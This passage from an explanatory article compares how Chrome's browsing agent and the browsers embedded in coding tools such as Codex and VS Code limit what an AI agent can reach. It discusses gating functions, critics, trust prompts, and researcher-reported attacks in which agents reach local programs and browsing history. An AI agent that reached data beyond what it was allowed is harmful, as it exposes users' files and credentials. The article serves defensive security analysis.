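Chrome already had a boundary between sites, and its designers asked how to apply that boundary to an agent that needs to cross it. The browsers embedded in coding tools had similar rules, but their vendors loosened them for convenience. In three of the products, the vendor relied on one answer from the user for much of the remaining protection, or treated that answer as sufficient when researchers reported a flaw.

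The two approaches differ most in how much a single mistake can expose. If Chrome's gating function wrongly allows the owner's webmail during the T-shirt task, the agent gains access to one more site, and the critic and the confirmations still apply. If a developer wrongly trusts a project in Codex or VS Code, that one click can expose every file the developer's account can read.

Chrome's advantage is less certain in practice than in design. Forever didn't test Chrome, and no outside test has measured how often the gating function or the critic makes mistakes. Zenity's attacks suggest that the agent can reach things the rules about websites don't cover well, such as programs on the same computer and the browsing history.

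The coding tools could keep most of their convenience with a narrower exception. To preview a project, the browser needs the files in the project's folder but not the developer's login keys. If the tool applied the folder limit to everything a page can start, the trust prompt would control only whether the project may run, and a wrong answer in the browser would expose one folder instead of the whole disk.
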